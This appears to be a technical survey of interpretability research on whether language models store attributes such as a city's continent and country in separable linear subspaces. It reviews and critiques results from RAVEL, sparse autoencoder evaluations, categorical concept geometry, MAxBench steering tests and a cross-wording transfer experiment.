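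MDAS gives the best evidence that continent is separate from country. On new cities, it changes the continent in 69% of pairs and has an isolation score of 92. That score is an average over five attributes, so even if every failure concerned country, the country would stay the same in about 60% of pairs. Under new templates, this lower bound is only 33%. Country and language were much harder to separate, and even MDAS did not isolate them from each other.

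Of the seven methods, RLAP is the closest to class means. Belrose and colleagues proved that if removing a subspace stops every linear classifier from detecting the class, that subspace must contain all the differences between class means. A linear probe classified new cities by continent with 96% accuracy at layer 7, yet exchanging the RLAP subspace changed the answer in only 21% of pairs. This suggests that a class-mean subspace could work well for identifying a city's continent but poorly for changing it. But this evidence is weak, because RLAP may not have removed all the linear information. Huang and colleagues also chose its settings for the best overall score, which can favour a small edit that leaves other attributes unchanged.

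Testing the probes on new wordings also proves little at this token position. Under new templates, their accuracy was 1.00 for nearly every attribute, including the pronunciation of verbs. But accuracy for pronunciation was 0.00 on new verbs, so that probe had only memorised the training verbs. When two templates both begin with the city's name, the probe gets the same input from both, because later words can't affect the state at the city. The interventions are a stronger test, because the words after the city still affect how the model uses the edited state.

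MDAS subspaces for country worked poorly on new cities in the early layers. The cause score was fairly high from layer 8 onward, but the isolation score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. This fits the gradual build-up of attributes that Geva and colleagues describe.

### Sparse autoencoders and the smaller test in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, limited the problem to two attributes, country and continent. They kept the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model knew. For each attribute they used one template, with five solved examples before the question. They learned masks that select which features to exchange, and compared four public SAEs with DAS and with a baseline that used the state's individual numbers (neurons).

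The table gives the accuracies at layer 1 in per cent. Each edit should change one attribute and preserve the other.

| Features exchanged | Country edit: country changes | Country edit: continent stays | Continent edit: continent changes | Continent edit: country stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |

The other three SAEs scored below the neurons. They also damaged the model's knowledge before any exchange. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer-1 states with one SAE's reconstructions, the model got almost every country and continent wrong.

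The neuron baseline, with an overall score of about 72, may not separate the two attributes at all. The 40 cities yield 1,600 interventions per attribute, which is the number of ordered pairs when a city can be paired with itself. Many of these pairs must share a continent, so the correct continent is the same before and after the edit. If nearly half the pairs share a continent, exchanging all the neurons would produce the first two neuron figures, and exchanging none would produce the last two. The mask sizes fit this explanation, since the country mask selected 89% of the neurons and the continent mask only 12%.

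DAS clearly does better, and Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that GPT-2 small has separate linear subspaces for country and continent. But they split the pairs at random, not the cities, so the same cities appear in training and testing. The continent subspace at layer 1 also took up about 160 of the model's 768 dimensions (21%), whereas 40 cities span at most 39 dimensions after centring. With a subspace that large, DAS could learn an edit that works only for these cities. The result shows that the model can respond to the two attributes separately, but not that the subspace represents continents in general.

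*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used RAVEL as one of eight measures to evaluate more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, scored best within the range of sparsity researchers usually prefer, 20 to 200 active features per state. SAEs with more than 400 active features scored even higher. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one feature.

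Karvonen and colleagues also describe feature absorption, a problem that may explain the weak continent scores. When one concept implies another, as pig implies mammal, an SAE can activate one fewer feature by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". France implies Europe in the same way. If a feature for France has absorbed Europe, exchanging only the remaining "Europe" feature will not move Paris to Asia. The SAE in the Llama-2 experiment shows this pattern, with a cause score on new cities of 15 for continent and 70 for country. Karvonen and colleagues did not test absorption on continents, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

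### Results from newer models

Later studies use newer models and a different test protocol, so the 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a general benchmark for finding where models represent the variables they use. RAVEL is not among the four tasks in the paper, but the published code includes versions of it for continent, country and language. In the paper's comparison, DAS performed best overall, and SAE features were no better than neurons.

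*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores for continent and country. It takes its baselines from the *MIB* results and adds a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides the hidden states into clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a few directions along which its members vary. A learned mask selects which centres and directions to exchange.

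| Model and attribute | PCA | SAE | DBM | DAS | MFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 85.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 64.1 | 62.8 |

Every method scores higher on continent than on country. Part of the gap may arise because RAVEL has six continents and 158 countries, so two random cities share a continent far more often than a country. Shafran and colleagues don't report the score of an edit that changes nothing, so we can't tell how far a continent score of 70 is above that baseline.

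Another of their tests comes close to using class means. When the mask could select only cluster centres in Gemma-2-2B, the score was 86 for continent and 59 for country, almost the same as with the full method. If Paris and Tokyo each belong to one cluster and the mask selects both centres, swapping them adds the difference between the two cluster averages to the state for Paris. An edit based on differences between averages can therefore work well for continents. But the clusters are computed from the states without continent labels, and a continent may consist of several clusters. Shafran and colleagues also tested ordinary mean differences, but only for steering text towards other concepts.

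*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains MDAS on RAVEL examples with five pairs about language for every pair about another attribute. This ratio is a choice that affects the balance between cause and isolation. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) keeps only the three most frequent continents in RAVEL and takes the same number of cities from each. It also counts distinct cities instead of repeated pairs, which more accurately reflects how much independent data there is.

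*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) learns a subspace without supplying correct answers. For continents, the researcher lists the possible answers and states that the edit should apply only to continent questions. Training uses pairs of cities. For a continent question, the target is the model's own distribution over the listed continents for the second city. For a language question, the target is the model's original distribution for the first city. Because the targets come from the model, cities the model gets wrong can stay in the data. On *MIB*, the method performed about as well as supervised subspace training with the same amount of data.

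*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial gains at locating variables in a competition based on *MIB*, so linear subspaces may not be the best option. Muratore and Mathis nevertheless keep to linear maps, because success with a more flexible map is weaker evidence about how the model itself represents the variable.

### Whether continent has its own direction

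The representation of a city's continent is probably partly separate from that of its country. MDAS changed the continents of new cities in Llama-2-7B and usually left their other attributes alone, and the continent scores in two newer models are also high. This would not be possible if the models stored only the country and always worked out the continent later.

The evidence for a single direction, or for the small subspace spanned by class means, is much weaker. The differences among six continent means span at most five dimensions, but the smallest DAS and MDAS subspaces that Huang and colleagues tried had 32, and for most attributes the larger ones, with 512 or 2,048, scored better. These subspaces may contain a compact continent code among much else. They may also contain many country-specific adjustments that together change which continent the model gives. Muratore and Mathis also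 mention earlier work showing that a learned subspace can change an output through a pathway unrelated to the feature it is named after.

A direct test would fit the class means for continents with each country weighted equally, and exchange only the five-dimensional subspace they span. It would leave whole countries out of the fit, since a new French city is a weak test if the fit already included other French cities. It would also report separately how often the country stays the same, because an average over five attributes can hide changes in country. Comparing the results with those of a five-dimensional DAS subspace trained on the same countries would show whether a low cause score comes from the class means or from the small number of dimensions.

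## Categories with many values: simplex geometry and the MAxBench benchmark

The means of six continents span at most five dimensions, within which they might lie at similar distances from one another, fall into close groups, or form a ring. Pushing a state from Africa towards Asia can also push it towards or away from Europe, depending on the arrangement.

### From directions to polytopes

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, work out the arrangement for the model's last step, where the model compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for each token. Their earlier theory covered binary concepts defined by word pairs such as "king" and "queen", and gave each concept a direction but no length. It left out concepts without natural pairs, such as "animal", since no word is the non-animal counterpart of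 "dog".

The new theory starts from a stricter definition of a steering vector. Adding the vector for "animal" must make animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of different animals. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

Let g(y) be the stored vector for token y, rescaled as in the earlier theory, and let v be the unit direction for "animal". Adding αv to the final hidden state changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

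α v · (g(dog) − g(cat)).

This change is zero only if both words have the same dot product with v. The same argument applies to every pair of animal words and every pair of non-animal words, so with a suitable choice of origin, the dot product is a constant b for all animal words and 0 for all others. Park and colleagues use b as the length of the vector for "animal".

Once each value has a vector with a length as well as a direction, these vectors can be subtracted. The contrast between Africa and Asia is the vector for Asia minus the vector for Africa. A category is represented by a polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of all its values. Two values give a line segment, and three usually give a triangle. The difference between two class means estimates the vector from one corner to another.

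A simplex is a polytope whose corners span as many dimensions as their number allows, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. In a poster on the same work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, Park, Choe and colleagues state that a category forms a simplex when, for every way of dividing probability among its values, some final state produces that division.

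Suppose, for example, that the three continent names are single tokens and that the vector for "Asia" lies exactly halfway between those for "Africa" and "Europe". The score for "Asia" is then always the average of the other two, so "Asia" can never be the most probable answer. A model that answers continent questions correctly must therefore have every continent at a corner. This alone does not make the shape a simplex, because a flat hexagon also has six corners. But in a regular hexagon, two opposite corners could never be the two most likely answers, while a simplex allows any pair.

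### Perpendicular steps down a hierarchy

Values can themselves contain categories, as "animal" contains mammals and birds. Park and colleagues prove that if all the vectors in such a hierarchy exist, the vector for a parent is perpendicular to the step from the parent to its child, and to the difference between two of its children. Under the same condition, they prove that the difference between two parents is perpendicular to the difference between two children of one of them, and that successive steps down the tree are perpendicular to each other.

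For places, the theorem implies that the step from Africa to Asia is perpendicular to the step from Japan to Vietnam. If this also held for hidden states in the middle layers, adding the Africa-to-Asia step could change the continent without favouring one Asian country over another. RAVEL's experiments test for this kind of separation.

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of the Gemma models. For each category w they estimated the vector

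v_w = (u · ḡ_w) u,  with u proportional to Cov(g_w)⁻¹ ḡ_w.

Here ḡ_w is the average rescaled vector of the category's words, Cov(g_w) is their covariance, and u has length one. The rescaled vocabulary has a mean of zero, so ḡ_w is a class mean minus the overall mean. The estimator is therefore related to the spread-corrected mean difference, but it uses the spread of only one class. Park and colleagues also stabilise the covariance before inverting it, as in regularised discriminant analysis.

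Park and colleagues fitted each vector on 70% of the category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. In theory, the normalised projection should be 1 for members and 0 for other words. The words used for fitting average 1 by construction, so only the held-out words provide a test. In Gemma-2B, the held-out words of most noun categories had projections near 1, and random words had projections near 0. When the stored vectors were shuffled among the words, the held-out projections fell to about 0. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar. A category direction fitted on some of the category's words therefore also works for others, at least among the stored vectors.

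The perpendicular differences are weaker evidence, because they can arise without any hierarchy of meaning. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose n random word vectors of length one are exactly perpendicular, the parent is the average of all n, and the child is the average of any m of them. The parent's dot product with itself and its dot product with the child are then both 1/n, so the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent, whichever words the child contains. This calculation uses plain averages, but it shows that the differences can be perpendicular just because the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

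A comparison with unrelated concepts doesn't settle the matter either. In the comparison Lee and colleagues describe, the cosine is near zero for the true parent but not for a random concept. If "mammal" and the random concept r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between (mammal − r) and r is −0.71. It is far from zero only because r has nonzero length and is subtracted from "mammal". Lee and colleagues also cite Golechha and Nandi's observation that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in such spaces.

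Cosines between categories that share no words provide a better check. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) report in a conference presentation of the work that cosines between category vectors reflect how the categories are related in WordNet. For siblings such as mammals and birds, this can't be because one category's words include the other's.

Park and colleagues also tested steering by adding the difference between two parents. This strongly changed the odds between words of those parents, but not between words of their children. At the output layer, this change depends only on the stored vectors, so it is the same for every prompt, and the test does not measure transfer between wordings. The method also works only for single-token words, which excludes most names of people and many places.

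### Continents and countries in the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with longer names and with hidden states in the middle layers. They used hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. In the place hierarchy, a city belongs to a country, the country to a region such as Eastern Asia, and the region to a continent.

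Their method, linear hierarchical encoding (LHE), approximates how the model gets from a child to its parent. For the prompt "Osaka is part of", they took the hidden state at the last token of "Osaka" and measured how small changes to it affect the representation of "Japan" in a later layer. Averaging these effects over many examples gives a linear map,

R(s) = Ws + b,

where s is the child's state. They then inverted the map approximately and applied the inverse to the parent's representation. The result is a direction, in the space of the children's states, that should mark membership of the parent.

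LHE can get a direction for Asia from the representation of "Asia" itself, without averaging the states of Asian countries. Sakata and colleagues could therefore fit the map on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test it on Asia and Africa. A mean difference can't give directions for continents left out of the fitting, because it needs examples of each class.

LHE was compared with two baselines. One averages the states of a parent's children, and the other trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier fitted to leave a wide margin between the classes. The SVM received part of the test data because it can't predict labels it has never seen. Accuracy is the share of children that each method assigns to the right parent. To test causality, each edit adds the direction of a chosen new parent and subtracts the old parent's direction at every layer. Causality is the share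 of these edits that make the model rate the new parent above the old one.

The table gives accuracy and then causality in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy.

| Domain | Class averages | SVM | LHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.52 / 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.89 / 0.65 |
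| Organisations | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

A linear map can thus recover parents within each domain, even in branches left out of its training data. Class averages are much less accurate, possibly in part because of the scoring rule, which picks the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the state. The rule has no threshold and does not subtract the overall mean, so it favors classes whose average is close to the typical state. This problem affects the causality test less, because that test adds a difference between two vectors. Class averages came closest to LHE on places, which is moderately encouraging for continent directions, although the score also covers countries and regions.

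Individual errors suggest that the levels have partly separate directions. LHE assigned the Chinese city of Leping to India but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia and in Asia. A method that first found the country and then looked up its region could not have given these answers. This concerns what LHE can read from the state, but the model may still use the country when it answers.

LHE worked best when it kept about 150–250 of the 3,000–5,000 dimensions in the hidden states. The useful subspace tends to differ between domains, so a map fitted on places cannot be expected to work for organisms. Within these subspaces, however, the hierarchies have very similar geometry. A category can therefore keep its shape while its directions change. The same could happen between two wordings of a question. Comparing only the distances between class means would then suggest transfer even though the old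 directions no longer worked. Sakata and colleagues used one prompt template throughout, so they did not test this.

### How co-occurrence produces a hierarchy

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a steering vector should do, while *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near each other. For symmetrical branches of WordNet, the co-occurrence theory predicts that the main axes of Word2Vec vectors separate broad groups first and finer ones later. The same pattern appears in the representations of language models.

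A table for four countries shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented and represent how strongly each pair of country names is associated in text.

| | Kenya | Ghana | Japan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ghana | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Vietnam | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The first axis of this table gives all four countries the same value and has a strength (eigenvalue) of 6. The second, with strength 4, gives the African and Asian countries opposite signs. Two weaker axes, each with strength 1, separate Kenya from Ghana and Japan from Vietnam, respectively. If the word vectors reproduce the table, the difference between the African and Asian means lies exactly along the second axis and is perpendicular to the difference between Kenya and Ghana, because the axes of a symmetric table are perpendicular.

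The continent axis is stronger than the country axes whenever countries on the same continent are more strongly associated than countries on different continents. The calculation doesn't use any rule about steering. Real branches are less symmetrical, so *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* concludes that the hierarchical geometry is robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

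This explanation supports using mean differences for continents, but a model could have such an axis without using it to answer continent questions, as with the map of places.

### Weekdays on a circle

Other statistics lead to other shapes. The days of the week are the best-known exception to one direction per concept, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied them in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025). According to *MAxBench*, they replaced the angle for one day, such as Monday, with the angle for another in a circular representation, then reconstructed the hidden state from the edited representation. This changed the model's predictions about periodic quantities such as days of the week.

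If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the vector from one day to the next turns by about 51° each time. The seven vectors add up to zero, so "one day later" has no constant direction. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday's state gives a point off the circle rather than Friday's state.

The mean difference between two days still separates them, and every day is still a corner of the polytope. But the shape fails the simplex condition because it is a flat heptagon, which occupies only two dimensions, while seven values could span six. If the output vectors had this shape, Monday and Thursday could never be the model's two most likely answers, because a day between or beside them would always score higher than one of the two.

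A circle therefore shows that not every feature is one-dimensional, but it still lies in a linear subspace, the plane that contains it. Steering within that plane is harder because a straight path from Monday to Thursday crosses the inside of the circle, where states correspond to no particular day. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Unordered categories may not form a circle. Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, so it has more in common with those days in text than with Friday. Animal classes have no such cyclical order. A model may need to represent uncertainty between any two of them, which a simplex allows but a circle does not.

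Continents are a less clear case because they have neighbours on the map. If hidden states vary smoothly with position, as the theory of word counts predicts for place names, the continent means could partly follow geography. The singular values of the centred means can test for this. Six means that are each 10 units from every other have five equal singular values of about 7.1, whereas six means evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10 have only two nonzero singular values, both about 17.3. Estimation error will add small values in the remaining dimensions, so the comparison with shuffled labels is needed here as well.

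### What MAxBench measures

*MAxBench* compares methods for finding categories with several values. Its six concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The first four have subcategories. For example, there are five countries from each of six continents, and the African ones are Egypt, Morocco, Kenya, Ethiopia and Madagascar.

For each country, animal or other entity, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The benchmark removes the final name and records the hidden state at the last remaining token, where the model is about to predict the name. It does this for four models, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, using one middle or later layer in each.

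The one-dimensional mean difference subtracts the average state of examples without the concept from the average state of examples with it. For countries, it compares sentences about countries with other sentences, so it represents whether a sentence is about a country but does not distinguish Africa from Asia.

The multidimensional version takes the difference between every pair of class means μ_i and μ_j, stacks these differences and keeps the k strongest axes. It gives the same axes as the centred class means if all classes have equal weight, because

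Σ (μ_i − μ_j)(μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ = K Σ (μ_i − μ̄)(μ_i − μ̄)ᵀ,

where the first sum runs over pairs, the second over the K classes, and μ̄ is the average of the class means. The benchmark tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 axes. Since six continent means span only five dimensions, the classes are probably individual countries rather than continents.

This version also keeps an offset, the average of all the concept's states. The axes and the offset define an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through the origin. Four other methods produce affine subspaces: PCA, factor analysis, the linear probe and the Schatten probe. Factor analysis separates shared variation from noise. The linear probe takes its axes from a trained classifier's weights, and the Schatten probe adds a penalty that favours few axes.

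The other methods compared include ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and steer a concept, and sparse autoencoders and MFA, which also appear in the RAVEL comparisons. For ordered concepts, another method fits a spline (a smooth curve) through the class means. A prompting baseline tells the model to write about the concept. An isotropic baseline draws points in all directions around the average state, without using the recovered axes.

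To test an affine subspace, the benchmark draws a random point from it,

s = Lz + b,

where the columns of L are the axes, b is the offset and z contains normally distributed numbers. It then replaces the model's current hidden state h with

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

The strength α decays as the model writes. Each test uses five instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary user requests, with 30 random points per instruction, for 150 outputs in total. If the subspace represents countries well, the outputs should mention a variety of countries.

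A language model gives each output the three AxBench ratings from 0 to 2, for concept, fluency and instruction-following. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures the diversity of the named entities and their categories. Its category part is the normalised entropy

−Σ p_c log p_c / log C,

where p_c is the share of mentions in category c and C is the number of categories, including one for anything that fits nowhere else. Outputs that mention only African countries get 0. Outputs that mention all six continents equally often, and nothing else, get 0.92 because the seventh category remains empty.

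The overall *MAxBench* score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so one poor score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.14, while their ordinary average is 1.63.

### The ranking

The table gives the overall scores, averaged over concepts and data splits.

| Method | Gemma (1B) | Gemma (27B) | Llama (8B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
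| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Mean differences, several dimensions | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| PCA | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| MFA | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Mean difference, one dimension | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
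| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Isotropic | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Prompting performs best in the three larger models. Among the methods that edit hidden states, multidimensional mean differences are at or near the top in every model. But the five affine methods can't be reliably ranked, because their standard deviations (0.11 to 0.50) are much larger than the differences between their results.

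The gap between one and several dimensions is larger, and *MAxBench* concludes that a single direction captures such concepts poorly. But the one-dimensional version also lacks the offset that the other version has, so its samples lie on a line through the origin. The random coefficient is negative half the time, which makes about half of the samples point away from the concept. Ordinary steering would add the direction with a positive sign. *MAxBench* reports that adding vectors this way often made the outputs collapse to a few entities, but the sampling procedure still puts the single direction at a disadvantage.

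The separate scores also point to the offset. If a single direction failed because it had too few dimensions, its outputs should cover only a narrow range of entities. In Gemma-3-1B, however, its diversity score was 1.42, close to the multidimensional version's 1.53. The single direction scored much lower on whether the concept appeared at all, at 0.63 against 1.64. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the diversity score is less informative when the outputs contain few mentions of the concept.

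A direct comparison supports this reading. When *MAxBench* set the offset of the affine methods to zero, their scores fell in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the correct centre (the isotropic baseline) did almost as well as points from the recovered subspace. In the other three models this baseline did much worse, so the subspace's axes matter there too.

In the additive model, the offset contains the overall average state and whatever the fitting sentences share. Subtracting one class mean from another cancels both. Replacing part of a hidden state with a point near this average probably puts the model in the state it is in just before naming a country, which would explain why the offset helps so much on this test. The offset is less relevant to whether the Africa–Asia difference is correct.

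A control with 20 unrelated nouns raises another doubt. These nouns should not share a small subspace, so they should score lower than real concepts. They did score lower in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their scores rose as the number of axes increased. But in Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods in Qwen-3.5-4B, some real concepts scored below the nouns.

The weekday results show that a subspace can work even when the values lie on a circle. The spline scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, against 1.76 for multidimensional mean differences. The corresponding scores were 1.71 and 1.81 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.73 and 1.71 in Qwen-3.5-4B. Leaving some days out lowered the spline's scores to 1.84, 1.69 and 1.64, respectively. The spline's advantage is inconsistent, perhaps because the test accepts any weekday. A test that required a particular day would penalise states inside the circle more heavily.

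### New instructions and held-out countries

*MAxBench* fits its subspaces on factual sentences that stop before a name, then tests steering on general instructions. It tunes the steering strength on five other instructions. The subspaces therefore work beyond the wording of the fitting sentences, at least for making a model talk about countries. The benchmark does not compare subspaces fitted on different wordings, so it can't distinguish a stable direction from one that changes with the wording but still raises the score.

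It also varies which entities are used in the fit. Each concept with subcategories has ten splits. Five leave out a whole subcategory, such as all African countries, and five leave out individual entities from every subcategory. The first kind is the harder test because the fit has no examples from the missing subcategory. The reported scores average over both kinds, so they don't show how much performance drops when a whole subcategory is left out.

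Counts of unseen entities come closer to measuring transfer. In Gemma-3-1B, outputs steered with multidimensional mean differences included 36 unseen countries on average, compared with 11 for the single direction. The averages were 35 and 8 in Gemma-3-27B, and 14 and 8 in Qwen-3.5-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single direction did slightly better, with 14 compared with 12.

However, *MAxBench* defines "unseen" in two ways. In one place it means absent from the fitting split, so Kenya is unseen when Africa is left out. In another it means absent from the whole list of 30 countries, so Kenya always counts as seen. Under the second definition, the counts do not measure whether the subspace recovers held-out countries.

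Under either definition, naming a new country is weak evidence that the recovered axes extend to it. The offset alone could make the model name a country, and the model's existing knowledge and the instruction may then determine which one. The isotropic baseline is the right comparison, but the counts don't include it. A stronger test for continent directions would fit the means on some countries from each continent, steer towards one continent and count how often the model names the countries there that were left out of the fit.

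## Continent questions asked in three wordings

Unlike RAVEL, a September 2026 preprint by Wei and colleagues tests new entities and new wordings together. They fitted a continent subspace on six countries in one wording and applied it, unchanged, to 48 other countries in two other wordings. This tests transfer, but a failure could come from either the new countries or the new wordings. The preprint is mainly about the order in which a model registers what a question asks for and forms the answer.

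### Six countries and one plane

Wei and colleagues call the three wordings A ("Which continent is Kenya located in?"), B ("On which continent is Kenya located?") and C ("What continent is Kenya in?"). All three end with the same instruction to give only the continent's name. The hidden states come from the last input position in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct.

The category subspace was fitted on template A, using Kenya and Nigeria for Africa, China and Thailand for Asia, and France and Spain for Europe. Each continent's class mean is the average of the hidden states for its two countries, and the overall mean μ is the average of all six. The subspace is then a plane, and the three class means serve as reference points.

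The test set has 16 countries from each continent, arranged in 24 pairs from different continents, such as Angola and Japan. Each question names one country, and the score compares its continent with that of the other country in the pair. Angola's state therefore counts as correct if it lies closer to the African reference than to the Asian one. Two wordings for each country give 96 questions. The unedited model ranked the correct continent above the paired one in all 96, so any error by the plane occurs on a question that the model gets right.

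### The score keeps the old centre

For a state h, let z be its centred component in the plane and κ_k the reference for continent k, also centred on μ. With c for the correct continent and p for the paired one, the score is

γ = ‖z − κ_p‖² − ‖z − κ_c‖².

It is positive when the state is closer to the correct reference. Multiplying out the squares cancels ‖z‖². The projection onto the plane also drops out, because the centred class means already lie in it. What remains is

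γ = 2 (μ_c − μ_p) · ( h − ½(μ_c + μ_p) ).

The score is therefore the ordinary mean-difference classifier for two continents, with the threshold halfway between their class means. All the means come from template A, so the threshold does too.

A template shift can therefore lower this score even if the direction transfers perfectly. The shift changes Angola's and Japan's scores by equal and opposite amounts, so one of the two can come out wrong. If that happened to every pair, the result would be 50%, the same as guessing.

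Adding the two scores of a pair cancels the threshold:

γ_Angola + γ_Japan = 2 (μ_Africa − μ_Asia) · (h_Angola − h_Japan).

The share of pairs with a positive sum would therefore be a recentred version of the test.

### Correct continents by layer

The table gives the share of the 96 questions on which the state was closer to the correct reference.

| Layer | Correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 69.8% | 67 of 96 |
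| 24 | 75.0% | 72 of 96 |
| 26 | 82.3% | 79 of 96 |
| 28 | 96.9% | 93 of 96 |
| 33 | 100% | 96 of 96 |

At layer 33, the direction computed from the class means of two countries per continent correctly classified all 48 new countries under both new wordings with the original threshold, so it transferred for reading at this layer. If the 48 countries were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

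The perfect score does not show that the direction stayed the same. With only two entities per class, sampling error may make up most of the fitted difference.

The lower scores are harder to interpret because the reported percentages fit several explanations. Information about the continent may not yet have reached the last position at layer 21, or it may be there but along a different direction under wordings B and C. The threshold may also have moved, or the plane may mostly reflect peculiarities of the six countries used to fit it.

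The experiment can't show whether the change of wording or the change of countries causes the errors before layer 33, because it lacks two parts of a two-by-two design. One missing test would apply the plane to new countries under template A, the old wording. Wei and colleagues already had the necessary states, because they ran all 48 test countries through that template, but they used those states only to build another direction. The other missing test would ask about the six old countries in the new wordings. None of the experiment's 168 questions does this, so it would take 12 more runs of the model.

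The choice of countries made the test easier in one respect. All 16 African test countries are sub-Saharan, like Kenya and Nigeria, so a direction for sub-Saharan Africa would score as well as one for the whole continent. Egypt and Morocco appear only in a small screening set of six countries, which Wei and colleagues used to choose layers. The Asian test countries are more varied than the two used in the fit, and include Qatar, Kuwait and Oman. But these three are paired with Norway, Poland and Romania, so the score doesn't measure whether they are closer to the African reference than to the Asian one, which would be the harder comparison. The Americas and Oceania are absent altogether.

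The wordings are also very similar. All three are direct questions that contain the word "continent", and the same instruction and formatting markers come between the question and the position where the state is recorded. The correct answer is the same word in all three. A statement to complete, a question in another language or a prompt without the instruction would be a much harder test. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, dropping an instruction and changing a space to a line break weakened steering in Gemma by about two thirds.

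### Removing the plane

Wei and colleagues tested whether the model uses the plane by subtracting z from each state, which deletes the state's component in the plane, and letting the model continue. Because z is measured from template A's mean, the edit also removes the new wording's shift within the plane.

Damage is measured by the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the correct continent minus that of the paired one, averaged over the tokens of each name. Any large edit may reduce the margin, so eight control edits each add a random vector of the same length as the deletion. The reported effect is the average loss in margin from the deletion minus the largest average loss from any of the eight controls.

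Deleting the plane did more damage than deleting the random vectors at every layer from 27 through 36, with each layer's 95% interval for the difference above zero. At layer 26, the correct continent could already be read from the plane for 82.3% of the questions, but deleting the plane there did no detectable damage beyond that of deleting the random vectors.

These results also support transfer, because the plane comes from A and the damage occurs under B and C. The random vectors are a lenient control, however, because they favor no direction, while hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A plane fitted on real states will probably contain some of the more variable directions, and deleting these could do more damage than deleting random ones even if they had nothing to do with continents. Planes fitted with false labels would be a stricter control. There are only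 14 other ways to divide the six countries into three pairs, so one could try them all.

### Angola against Japan

Wei and colleagues also built a separate direction for every pair of countries. For Angola and Japan, for example, they subtracted Japan's state under template A from Angola's, removed the part in the continent plane and a component from an auxiliary task, and scaled the rest to length one. They call this a request direction because it indicates which of the two countries the question is about. They then checked whether it still placed the two countries on the correct sides under templates B and C.

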